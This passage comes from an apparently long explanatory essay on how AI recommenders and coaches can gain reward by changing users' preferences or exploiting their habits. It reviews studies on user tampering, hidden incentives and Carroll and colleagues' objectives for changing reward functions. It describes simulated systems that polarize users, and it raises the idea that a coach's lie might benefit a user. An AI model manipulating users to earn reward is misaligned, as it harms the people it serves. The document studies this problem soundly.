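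The theorem covers a single decision, but the coach makes one every week. One solution is to analyse each decision separately, as *MONA* (2025) does. It compares ordinary reinforcement learning with a short-sighted method that credits each action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. An ordinary learner has a control incentive over every state and reward from its action to the end of the training horizon, while a short-sighted one has it only over the immediate state, reward and approval. A coach rewarded only for the coming Sunday would gain nothing by changing what the nurse wants in the spring, but it could still gain by changing what the nurse wants within the week.

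### When the user is part of the environment

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for when a recommender manipulates its users' opinions to increase engagement over time. They call it learnable if there is an influence incentive, meaning that recommendations can affect the reward through the user's hidden preferences and some change in those preferences would raise the expected reward. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations couldn't affect later preferences.

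Exploitation, as defined, can be tested by training one system on simulated users who can change and another, with the same set-up, on simulated users who can't, then comparing the two. The second system can't be trained on real people. Even in simulation, two training runs rarely produce identical policies, so a difference between the systems in one situation means little unless it exceeds the usual variation between runs.

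Earlier researchers studied a similar problem, in which a system tampers with its own reward function. For example, a coach that asks the nurse what a good life is and then scores itself by the answer could raise its score by asking leading questions. Several remedies exist for reward tampering, but Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most don't work for user tampering.

These remedies assume that the system can misestimate the correct answer but cannot change it. The nurse's preferences, however, can change. Most of the remedies also require that the user's true preferences leave no trace in what the system observes next. But a recommender needs to observe clicks, which are traces of preferences, to learn what to recommend. The reward function still works as the company intended, with the Sunday score as the reward, but the person who gives the score has changed.

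Rewarding the system according to a model of the user's initial preferences could work in principle, but people also change for their own reasons. Someone who becomes interested in politics would keep getting little political content because the model would be out of date. Updating the model from the person's behaviour would again let the system earn reward by changing their preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that designers would need to know how people's preferences would change without the system.

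### A recommender that learned to polarize

Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested whether an ordinary learning algorithm would exploit user tampering. Their simulated recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It receives a reward of 1 for each click. It has access to the number of articles shown and clicked from each source, but not to the user's click probabilities.

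There are five users. The strong left user clicks on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. For the moderate left user, the probabilities are 0.3 for left-wing, 0.25 for centrist and 0.1 for right-wing articles. The two right-wing users have the same probabilities with left and right swapped. The centrist clicks on centrist articles with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.2.

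The rule that makes tampering possible applies whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, or the reverse. It multiplies the user's probability of clicking on articles from their own side by a random factor that averages more than 1, and caps that probability at 0.75. Centrist users don't change.

The recommender learned by Q-learning, which estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each action in each situation. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple version that provably approaches the best policy, so that it would find tampering if tampering paid. They then ran the trained recommender for 10,000 episodes with each user. With left-wing users it followed a clear sequence:

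- In the first quarter, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning.
- In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked on them.
- In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often.

Right-wing users got the same sequence with left and right swapped, while the centrist got mostly centrist articles throughout. The results were the same for four users who had not been part of training. The second stage is hard to explain except as exploitation, because the recommender gave up clicks during that stage, and only with users it could change.

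How far this applies to real people depends on the built-in rule. If we assume for simplicity that the recommender knows the strong left user's leaning from the start, and that each right-wing article raises the chance of a left-wing click by a fixed percentage, the best policy is as follows.

| Rise per right-wing article | Right-wing articles shown first | Expected clicks out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
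| 2% | 0 | 12.0 |
| 3% | 4 | 12.1 |
| 5% | 12 | 14.1 |
| 10% | 7 | 18.0 |

Below about 2.6%, tampering doesn't increase the total reward. The rule also makes tampering unusually rewarding because the polarization never fades and a user who dislikes the articles can't leave. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization, but they describe it as greatly simplified. Their simulation shows that a standard algorithm can discover and use such an effect without being told about it, but not that the effect is large enough in real users to reward tampering.

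They also tried a crude alternative that recommended articles at random for the first ten, then stuck to whichever source had done best. It got about as much reward as the trained recommender, which suggests that a system can avoid deliberate tampering without losing much reward. But Q-learning still learned to polarize users each time they retrained it.

### Routes through habit

A system can also exploit people without changing what they want. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulated users who choose partly by planning and partly by habit:

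value of an action = β × value by planning + (1 − β) × value by habit

Users choose actions partly by planning, which is based on where an action leads, and partly by habit, which is based on how rewarding the action has been in the past. The lower β is, the more their choices depend on habit. Users can pursue a healthy goal, wait, or go on social media, where a short visit can turn into a long one with unpleasant after-effects. The recommender gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it.

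Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each kind of user. When most content was highly addictive, users of a recommender built to maximize engagement mostly came to choose short-term rewards over their best long-term option. When most content was not addictive, users gradually left the platform for healthier activities. Adding a second module that was rewarded when users stayed away reduced compulsive use, but many users then left altogether. Moderate use became more stable when both modules learned from every interaction.

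All of this could happen without any change in what the simulated users found rewarding. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of hooks, the recommender benefited from a weakness in how people choose. The users were artificial and their world was designed to include that weakness, but the case shows why a circle for preferences is not enough. If the nurse might start opening the app out of habit, the coach's diagram also needs a circle for habit.

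### Incentives that training hides

The coach might never learn to change the nurse, even if it would gain from doing so, because only the coming Sunday counts in its training. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines how reliable this protection is. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data that the system itself causes, for example by changing its users' interests or driving some users away.

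Krueger and colleagues distinguish incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if the learner would tend to learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden if not. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. With a one-week horizon, the incentive to lower the nurse's expectations over several months is present but should be hidden.

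Two unit tests check when hidden incentives become revealed. Each is a problem so simple that a learner will almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. One is a prediction task with two random numbers that both average zero. The best guess for each is zero, but guessing above 0.5 for one makes the other easier to predict in the next round. A learner fails the test if it makes a bad guess now to get an easier task later.

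The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the agent's reward by 0.5 now but lowers it by 1 in the next round. An agent trained only on the current reward should therefore defect, and it passes the test if it does. Cooperation is the warning sign, even though it sounds like the better behaviour, because the agent is giving up reward now to improve its situation later, as the recommender did when it showed left-wing users right-wing articles.

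Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Many learners now failed, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each learner's own training was as short-sighted as before, but the outer loop of selection favoured learners that had improved their own future situation, because they were doing better when it chose which ones to copy.

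Failures occurred even when selection happened after every round, so a longer time horizon is not the only explanation. An agent that cooperates now has probably cooperated before, so cooperation tends to coincide with good rewards. This correlation can mislead a learner even without an outer loop. Short-sighted Q-learning ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, though only from specially chosen starting conditions.

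Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. It rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so a learner that improves one copy leaves the benefit to the next learner. In the unit tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping didn't work in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. Showing an article to one type of user increased that type's interest in similar articles, and users came back more often when shown articles they liked. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate, but also made users' interests change faster and further. At accuracies above 60%, it changed interests more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. The researchers had built some shift into the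 simulation, so the finding is that selection increased it. Context swapping made no significant difference to this increase, and Krueger and colleagues think that's because the copies had grown too different for one policy to suit them all. A personal coach would face the same problem, since what it has learned about one nurse may be useless or harmful with another.

### A/B tests and retraining

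Product teams also run an outer loop, which can reveal an incentive that the training had hidden. They build several versions of a system, A/B test them on different groups of users, keep the version that scores best and train the next one from there. Suppose the coaching company has three versions, all trained to optimise only for the coming Sunday, and each happens to favour one of the tactics in the first section's table. If the company compares their scores in week 1, it will keep the version that praises the nurse just before the survey. If it waits until week 4, it will keep the one that talks the nurse out of teaching, which scores 9 against 8 for honest pressure.

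The strength of this effect in practice is uncertain. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on how training could produce AI systems that deceive their developers, notes that outer loops may select much more weakly than the training inside them. A team that compares two versions twice a year is unlikely to stumble on a subtle way to change its users. Automated tuning that tries hundreds of versions and replaces them every few days is closer to the conditions under which Krueger and colleagues' learners failed.

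A team can extend its diagram to cover this by adding a square for the choice of which version to keep and a diamond for the number used to make that choice. It should then trace the routes again over the whole length of the test. Moving users between versions every week would work somewhat like context swapping, but it would also disrupt coaching and hide delayed harm. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model people whose way of evaluating outcomes can change over time. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, they warn that it is often not obvious whether a system is truly short-sighted.

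Retraining adds another feedback loop, because the system learns from users it has already influenced. Some of the change in their behaviour will have other causes. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) model both sources of change together and work out when repeated retraining keeps up with them. Keeping up only means that the system performs well, so a coach that adapts perfectly to a nurse's lower expectations may still have caused them.

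A large field experiment shows how retraining can undo an attempt to help users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a week-long campaign that a Chinese short-video platform ran in 2022. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted the ranking of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. The study compared 100,000 users whose feeds had the boost with 100,000 whose feeds did not. In the group with the boost, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign. The effect is surprisingly large, since only 18.5% of that group received one of these reminders, compared with 2.3% of the others, and the boost stopped once a user had received one.

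Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would have liked, and that it learned to show more from their response to the reminders. On this account, users' tastes stayed the same and the recommender got better at serving them, at the expense of their sleep. A short A/B test would have missed the lasting part of the effect. Even with a long test that measured only time spent, the company could not have determined whether the recommender had changed its users or had just found what kept them awake.

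## Choosing which of a person's changing preferences to serve, and over what period

Once the coaching company knows that its coach could gain by changing what the nurse wants, it has to decide whether to judge the change by the nurse's earlier or later preferences. A nurse who wants to teach might sincerely object to losing that wish, then just as sincerely approve once it was gone. In their 2024 paper on changing and influenceable reward functions, Carroll and colleagues model this problem formally and compare eight ways to resolve it.

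They begin with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food, and it isn't obvious which request it should follow. Now suppose its developers trained it to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned in training that soothing her worries about her health raises satisfaction more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It soothes her, and she keeps eating badly but ends up truly satisfied. By then she approves of what the assistant did, though she might have been horrified by it at the start.

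### A model in which the judge can change

Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov decision process, which consists of states of the world, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) lets the reward function change too. It has five parts, written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of states of the world, such as the nurse's shifts and job applications.
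- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A single cognitive state is written θ.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T gives the probabilities of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the action.
- R_θ is the reward function of a person in cognitive state θ, meaning how that person would rate any given step.

A cognitive state includes anything about a person that affects their ratings, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Carroll and colleagues chose this broad term because current methods for learning rewards from feedback can't reliably separate a changed preference from a bad mood or a false belief.

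The model adds a way to ask how a person in one cognitive state would rate events that happen while they are in another. For example, the nurse in January can have a view about a future in which the nurse has happily given up on teaching. Treating θ as part of the state of the world and keeping a single reward function would either rate each moment by the person's preferences at that moment, which is only one of the eight options, or leave the choice among them open.

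A policy is optimal for a cognitive state θ if it maximizes the total rating that a person in that state would give. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal for every reachable state, meaning every state that some policy could bring about. Advice on sleeping after night shifts may suit every version of the nurse, but advice on whether to teach probably doesn't.

To define influence, Carroll and colleagues compare a policy with an inaction baseline, a policy of always doing nothing. A policy influences the person if the sequence of cognitive states has different probabilities under it than under inaction. An objective creates an incentive for reward influence if, for every optimal policy π*,

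P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} under π*) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} under inaction)

This definition is broader than the instrumental control incentive in the previous section, which covers only influence that is a means to reward. If a company rewarded a system only for acting randomly, and those actions happened to change its users, the system would have an incentive for reward influence even though changing users brought no reward. The definition also covers good influence, so a well-designed maths tutor has this incentive too.

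### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob's ratings depend on his state.

| Who is rating | Nothing shown | Conspiracy theories shown |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

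Natural Bob objects to the conspiracy theories even for times when he would believe them, while Bob the believer wants them even for times when he wouldn't believe them. No policy is best for both, so it is unclear which policy the AI should follow.

Suppose the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them. The first conspiracy theory lowers the total by 100, because natural Bob rates it, and each later one raises it by 100.

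| Steps | Total if the system always influences Bob | Total if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |

When the system optimizes over three or more steps, its best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. A stronger objection from natural Bob only raises the number of steps needed. If he rated the first conspiracy theory at −1,000, influencing him would become the best policy at 13 steps.

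Carroll and colleagues argue that even if the numbers are right, concluding that Bob is better off as a believer assumes that his ratings before and after the change are on a common scale, and that wellbeing over time is a simple sum. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Natural Bob also can't protect himself by exaggerating his objection, since Bob the believer could exaggerate in return.

Maximizing the sum of a person's ratings can go against what every version of that person wants. In another of the paper's examples, someone in one cognitive state rates the system's inaction at 5 and its influence at 0, and in the other state rates them at 25 and 20. Both versions prefer inaction, which gives a total of 50 over ten steps if the person stays in the first state. But a system that influences the person for nine steps and then stops gets a total of 185, because it keeps them in the state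 where they rate everything higher. An AI coach could similarly raise its total by making its users more generous raters.

### Judging by the present, the end or the beginning

Let r(θ, t) be the rating that a person in cognitive state θ would give to step t. The person starts in θ₀, is in θₜ at step t and ends in θ_H. The sums below run over all steps up to the horizon H, and the system maximizes their expected value.

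| Objective | What the system maximizes |
|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t) |
| Final reward | Σ r(θ_H, t) |
| Initial reward | Σ r(θ₀, t) |
| Natural-shift reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ under inaction) × r(θ, t) |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t), but only with policies under which θ develops as it would under inaction |
| Myopic reward | r(θₜ, t) for the current step alone |
| Privileged reward | Σ r(θ*, t) for one chosen cognitive state θ* |
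| ParetoUD | No single sum: the policy must be at least as good as inaction for every θ, and no other such policy may be better for one θ without being worse for another |

Real-time reward adds up a person's ratings over time, as when the company totals the coach's Sunday scores or a recommender is trained on total clicks. It is appealing because the person who lives through each moment is the one who rates it. But optimizing it also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and with the first section's invented scores, it favours talking the nurse out of teaching, by 29 points to 26.

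The case for final reward is that people often understand their lives better in hindsight. But it would lead the coach to seek the nurse's approval at the end, regardless of how it got that approval. Under this objective, influencing Bob gets a higher reward than inaction even over a single step. He is a believer by the time he gives his rating, so he gives 100, whereas natural Bob would have given 10 for inaction. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to standard RLHF, where raters judge an answer after reading all of it, when it may already have swayed them. The comparison fits a coach rated by its own users, but it is loose for ordinary chatbots, whose paid raters often judge other people's conversations.

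Under initial reward, the coach would judge every week by what the nurse wanted in January. Changing what the nurse wants later can't change that standard, but one problem is lock-in, where a system keeps a person's preferences as they were at the start. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training begins, the policy that earns the most reward is to keep him one, and to draw him back if he drifts away by chance. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that learns what a user wants while the user still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if the user would otherwise have come to question them. Asking again later may not help, since a locked-in person can repeat the old answer.

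Lock-in can also work by keeping people from trying things. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which players come to enjoy whatever task they do. A robot partner that serves a player's initial dislike of handling onions has a reason to block the player from picking one up, in case the player starts to like it. A coach that served the nurse's January ambition could have a similar reason to talk the nurse out of a trial week on a children's ward. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems which hold users to their past preferences will become increasingly misaligned as a society's norms change.

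Serving someone's initial preferences can also lead a system to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, a man named Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it and would hate the life if he did. An AI assistant could get him to pursue it. Under initial reward, the assistant pushes Derek into poetry and keeps him there because his earlier self would approve, even though he rates every step as a poet at −10.

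Final reward handles Derek no better, and it fails in a stranger way. The best policy pushes him to write until the last step and then stops, which seems to make him admire poets again just before his preferences are used to evaluate the result.

### Judging by what would have happened anyway

Natural-shift reward is meant to avoid lock-in by rating events according to the preferences the person would have had without the system. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the nurse would have given up on teaching by June without the coach. Then events in June get 30% of their rating from the preferences of a nurse who has given up and 70% from those of a nurse who hasn't. Someone has to estimate these chances. Carroll and colleagues had already proposed in 2022 that designers estimate the preference shifts a recommender would cause before releasing it.

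This objective allows a person's preferences to change, but only as they would have changed without the AI. If the nurse would have stayed bitter and exhausted without the coach, the objective evaluates the coach's work using a bitter and exhausted nurse's preferences. The objective doesn't help Derek either. He would have kept wanting to be a poet without the assistant, so the assistant still pushes him to become one.

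Constrained real-time reward forbids influence. The coach may raise the Sunday scores only in ways that leave the nurse's cognitive states developing as they would have without the coach. This is very restrictive because cognitive states include beliefs and emotions. Even telling the nurse about a grant for trainee teachers could break the rule, if the news changed how the nurse rated anything. Taken literally, the rule would also forbid the coach from preventing the nurse from becoming depressed.

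### Ignoring the future, or choosing one judge

Myopic reward counts only the current step. It protects Bob in his natural state, when he rates a conspiracy theory at −100, but if he is already a believer, the system reinforces his beliefs. It also leads the system to push Derek into poetry, because Derek likes the push while he is ambitious. For the coach, this objective favours praise just before the Sunday question.

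With privileged reward, the company picks one cognitive state and judges everything by the person's preferences in that state. It might choose the nurse after a good night's sleep, with accurate information about teaching. This can work well if the choice is right, but the choice is hard, and the company would be deciding which version of the nurse is the real one. Even a well-chosen judge can approve of changing the person into someone who disagrees with that judge, as when the ambitious Derek is the judge and the assistant makes him a poet.

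### Helping only where every version of the person agrees

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD as a way to allow some influence without deciding in general which influence is legitimate. The UD stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if, for every reachable cognitive state θ,

expected total rating of π by θ ≥ expected total rating of inaction by θ

Inaction always passes this test, so a second condition requires the system to choose a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better according to one θ and at least as good according to all the others. The first condition resembles the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's suggested test for nudges, which is that people should approve of them both before and after being nudged.

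The following invented ratings show how this would work for the coach. Each figure is the total rating that one version of the nurse would give four weeks of coaching.

| What the coach does | Nurse who wants to teach | Nurse who no longer does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 24 |
| Gives advice on sleep | 22 | 26 |
| Helps with the application for teacher training | 26 | 18 |
| Talks the nurse out of teaching | 12 | 32 |

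Only the sleep advice beats inaction for both versions of the nurse, so ParetoUD selects it. Initial reward would select helping with the application. Final reward would select talking the nurse out of teaching, because the resulting nurse gives the highest rating in the table.

ParetoUD keeps the coach from manipulating the nurse here, but also from helping with what the nurse cares about most. The coach can't help with the application because a possible future version of the nurse no longer wants to teach, even though that version may never exist unless the coach causes the change. This is a serious weakness for a persuasive system, because the more ways it could change a person, the more cognitive states are reachable, and the preferences in any one of them can rule out an action.

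ParetoUD still doesn't always allow inaction. Inaction always satisfies its condition of unambiguous desirability, but fails its condition of Pareto efficiency whenever another option is better for some versions of a person and worse for none. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would disagree about which career is better, but both think that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore lets the assistant encourage either career and rules out inaction. This contradicts the claim by Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD and that robustness alone therefore makes the objective trivial. Their practical worry, that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real situations, is more convincing.

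The objective can also permit influence that closely resembles manipulation. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. The original Charlie is pleased, but the anxious Charlie, who now wants three, rates two units at −5. ParetoUD still selects this policy because no version of Charlie would rather the assistant had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues mark the case as hard to assess. The test compares outcomes without separately assessing how the system produced them, so a policy that influences someone through their fears can pass.

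### What a longer horizon changes

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether short horizons prevent unwanted influence. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

1. It makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing the nurse's ambition takes ten weeks, a coach trained on four-week periods can't complete the change during training.
2. It makes slow influence more worthwhile. Time that the coach spends changing the nurse is time it could have spent raising the score in other ways, and a longer horizon leaves more time to earn this back.
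3. It brings delayed costs into the total, so influence that backfires later stops paying.

Clickbait shows why the last effect matters. In the paper's example, a misleading headline gets a higher reward than ordinary news at first, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. A recommender with a horizon of one step shows clickbait to every user who still trusts it, while one whose horizon is always at least two steps shows ordinary news. Praise before the Sunday question would work the same way if the nurse eventually realized what the praise was for.

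A horizon with a fixed end can also encourage manipulation. If rewards after a set date don't count, the best policy in the clickbait example is to show news until the last step and then clickbait, since the user's disillusionment comes too late to count. A coach trained on one-year episodes would have a similar reason to flatter the nurse in December. In the clickbait example, looking a fixed distance ahead from every step removes this problem.

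Influence can also give more total reward than doing nothing only over medium horizons. In one example from the paper's appendix, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 at every step, while influence gives −10 for two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on downwards.

| Horizon | Total from influence | Total from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

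Influence is the better choice only at horizons from 6 to 15. A team that tested its system at horizons of 4 and 20 would find no incentive to influence users and could then release it with a horizon of 10. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case where influence is the better choice at every odd horizon but no even one, though this is unlikely to arise in practice.

They also prove a theorem about real-time reward over long horizons. It applies when there are finitely many states and actions, nothing happens by chance, and the person has only two cognitive states. The system can move the person from the original cognitive state to the new one, but the change can't be reversed. If the long-run average rating can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, every optimal policy makes the change once the horizon is long enough.

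The proof compares a one-time loss with a gain that never ends. Reaching the new state takes a finite number of steps, so the loss along the way does not affect the long-run average, while the total gain grows with every step after that. Suppose the coach loses 6 points in all while talking the nurse out of teaching, and the Sunday score is then half a point higher every week. The coach recovers the loss 12 weeks after the change. If the nurse resisted twice as hard and the loss doubled, this would take 24 weeks.

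The theorem applies to good influence as well as bad. Its conditions can be met by a nurse who retrains and comes to love teaching, or by one who learns to expect less. The most doubtful condition is that the change lasts forever. If the nurse's ambition came back every spring, the coach would have to work to lower it again each year, and might do better by helping with the application.

### What "long-term benefit" leaves open

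Anderson and colleagues want developers to reward long-term benefit instead of momentary approval. This roughly settles the period to measure, but not which of the person's preferences should define benefit. If the company adds up a year of Sunday scores, it is using real-time reward. If it asks the nurse at the end of the year whether the coaching was worthwhile, it is using something close to final reward. Anderson and colleagues' proposal to prefer conversations that end in less regret is also close to final reward. Measuring progress towards the goals the nurse set in January is closest to initial reward. Rewarding sleep or a place on a course comes closest to privileged reward, since the company decides in advance what counts as a good life.

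The two most natural objectives for long-term benefit therefore leave the most room for changing the user. A company that extends its horizon from a week to a year should check for slow preference shifts that it had no reason to look for before.

A system can also have a long horizon even if it seems to consider only its next choice. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by its predicted effect on how long the user would keep watching in that session, which depended partly on what the system would recommend next. Carroll and colleagues argue that, under idealized conditions, a system whose predictor is repeatedly retrained on the results of its choices ends up with the best policy for the whole session. Its effective horizon is the longest period that any of its metrics covers. The same would apply to a coach that picked each reply by its predicted effect on the nurse's wellbeing six months later.

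Real systems may be far from ideal at optimizing over long periods. *Advantage Amplification* (2019) describes evidence that changes in the quality and number of advertisements slowly alter how likely people are to click over months. A recommender may have to look 10,000 to 100,000 steps ahead to account for such effects, and the long-term effect of any one recommendation is often much smaller than differences in immediate reward. This makes it hard for a system to learn how to manipulate people slowly, and just as hard for it to learn that something slowly harms them, even though catching such harm was the reason for looking further ahead.

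### Whether every objective really fails

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk causing undesirable influence or are too cautious. The table shows the best policy under seven of them in three of the examples. In Bob's example, he starts in his natural state and the horizon is at least three steps. The table omits privileged reward because its results depend on the choice of judge.

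| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Makes him a conspiracy theorist | Leaves him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Makes him a conspiracy theorist | Pushes him into poetry, stops at the last step | News |
| Initial | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Natural-shift | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
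| Constrained real-time | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait until he is disillusioned |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD do well in all three examples, but only because doing nothing happens to be a good choice in each. In the clickbait example, showing ordinary news counts as doing nothing.

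These are toy examples with a handful of states and made-up ratings, which Carroll and colleagues rightly describe as proofs of existence. They show that each objective can go wrong, but not how often it would go wrong for a real coach. Most of what a coach does in a week may be uncontroversial, and an objective that fails Derek could still work well for those tasks. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without any theory of changing selves.

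They have a stronger argument that doesn't depend on these eight objectives. It keeps Bob's ratings but changes the story. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised, she is energetic and rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the recommender should leave Bob alone. But the two cases are mathematically identical, so any rule that looks only at the states, actions and ratings must treat them the same.

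One objection is that the model leaves out what makes the cases different. Diana may have signed up for a trainer because she knows she won't want to exercise once she is on the sofa, whereas Bob never asked for conspiracy theories, which are also false. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on an incomplete description, but doubt that anyone could get all the relevant information from users and put it into a reward. They suggest letting people rate the change from one cognitive state to another, which would give meta-preferences an explicit place in the model. A company could at least ask the nurse in January which changes of mind would be welcome. That would distinguish many cases like Bob's from those like Diana's, but it wouldn't help where people have never thought about the change or have conflicting views about it.

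### What counts as doing nothing

Three of the objectives, and the definition of influence, depend on the inaction baseline. It is unclear what inaction would be for a recommender, which has to show something. Researchers who study how social media algorithms amplify content have compared those algorithms with showing the newest posts first, random recommendations, other algorithms and no platform at all. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. The choice affects the result, because if clickbait had been the default, constrained real-time reward would have required the system to disillusion its users.

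Inaction by the coach could mean that the nurse never installs the app, that the app stays silent, or that it asks only the Sunday question. These are not equivalent, because even asking how satisfied the nurse is could change what the nurse wants. Kanwal and Tran review research suggesting that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. Another possible baseline is a human coach, since the nurse might otherwise have hired one. By that standard, a good deal of influence would count as normal.

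Whichever baseline the company picks, it can't observe how this nurse would have developed under it. It can only compare groups of users or rely on a model. Carroll and colleagues advise being especially careful about influence in settings where inaction is hard to define. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't help the company choose a baseline, and for a system that talks to someone every day, that choice may decide whether its influence looks harmful.

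### Attempts to go further

Later work has mostly extended the model. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) treats change over time as an open challenge and describes methods that judge people's satisfaction over whole courses of events instead of single outputs. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that a system should follow some changes in a person's moral preferences and ignore others. It suggests reweighting the data when a change is legitimate and using noise-tolerant training methods when answers merely fluctuate. Choosing between these approaches requires knowing why the person's answers changed. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues question whether preferences adequately represent human values. If they are right, even a perfect way of combining the ratings a person gives at different times could miss what matters.

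Kanwal and Tran offer the most direct extension. They still treat preferences as something the system can change, but divide them into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. They also track the person's beliefs separately. This would help with the nurse, because giving up on teaching after learning how few posts there are is different from giving up because the coach exaggerated the shortage. Finally, they distinguish between the actions a system learns and the design its makers choose, such as the wording of the Sunday question.

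In their version the system maximizes an estimate of the person's true wellbeing, but only with policies that satisfy certain constraints, which they treat as meta-preferences. One is inner coherence. It limits how much the layers of a person's preferences conflict, added up over time:

Σ γᵗ × D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε

Here D measures the disagreement between layers at time t in situation sₜ, which consists of the world and the person's beliefs about it. The factor γ can give less weight to conflict in the distant future, and ε is the amount of conflict the designers will tolerate. Another constraint, reflective endorsement, limits how dissatisfied the person would be when looking back from the end on the whole course of events.

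Both constraints would rule out some bad coaching, such as advice that satisfies a momentary wish but sacrifices something the nurse values and later regrets losing. But neither would reliably stop the coach from talking the nurse out of teaching. The ambition to teach causes inner conflict while the nurse is stuck on night shifts, so removing it would make the nurse's preferences more coherent. The contented nurse would also endorse the change in retrospect, for the same reason that it scored well under final reward. Kanwal and Tran also want preferences to stay grounded in accurate beliefs and protected against manipulation. Protecting the nurse's ambition would depend mostly on those two requirements, and the second can help only if the designers have already decided which influence counts as manipulation.

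## Deciding which influence to allow when manipulation can benefit the user

Manipulation sometimes benefits people. An AI coach that lies to keep someone exercising may add years to that person's life. A company might adopt a benefit criterion, which allows any influence that leaves the user better off, because it already measures wellbeing and wouldn't have to define manipulation. This criterion would allow the coach's lie if it improved the user's life.

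### Six cases in which everyone benefits

These invented cases make it possible to compare the benefit criterion with its rivals.

| Case | What the coach does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Shows a user, from the user's own records, that short nights are followed by bad days | The user goes to bed earlier |
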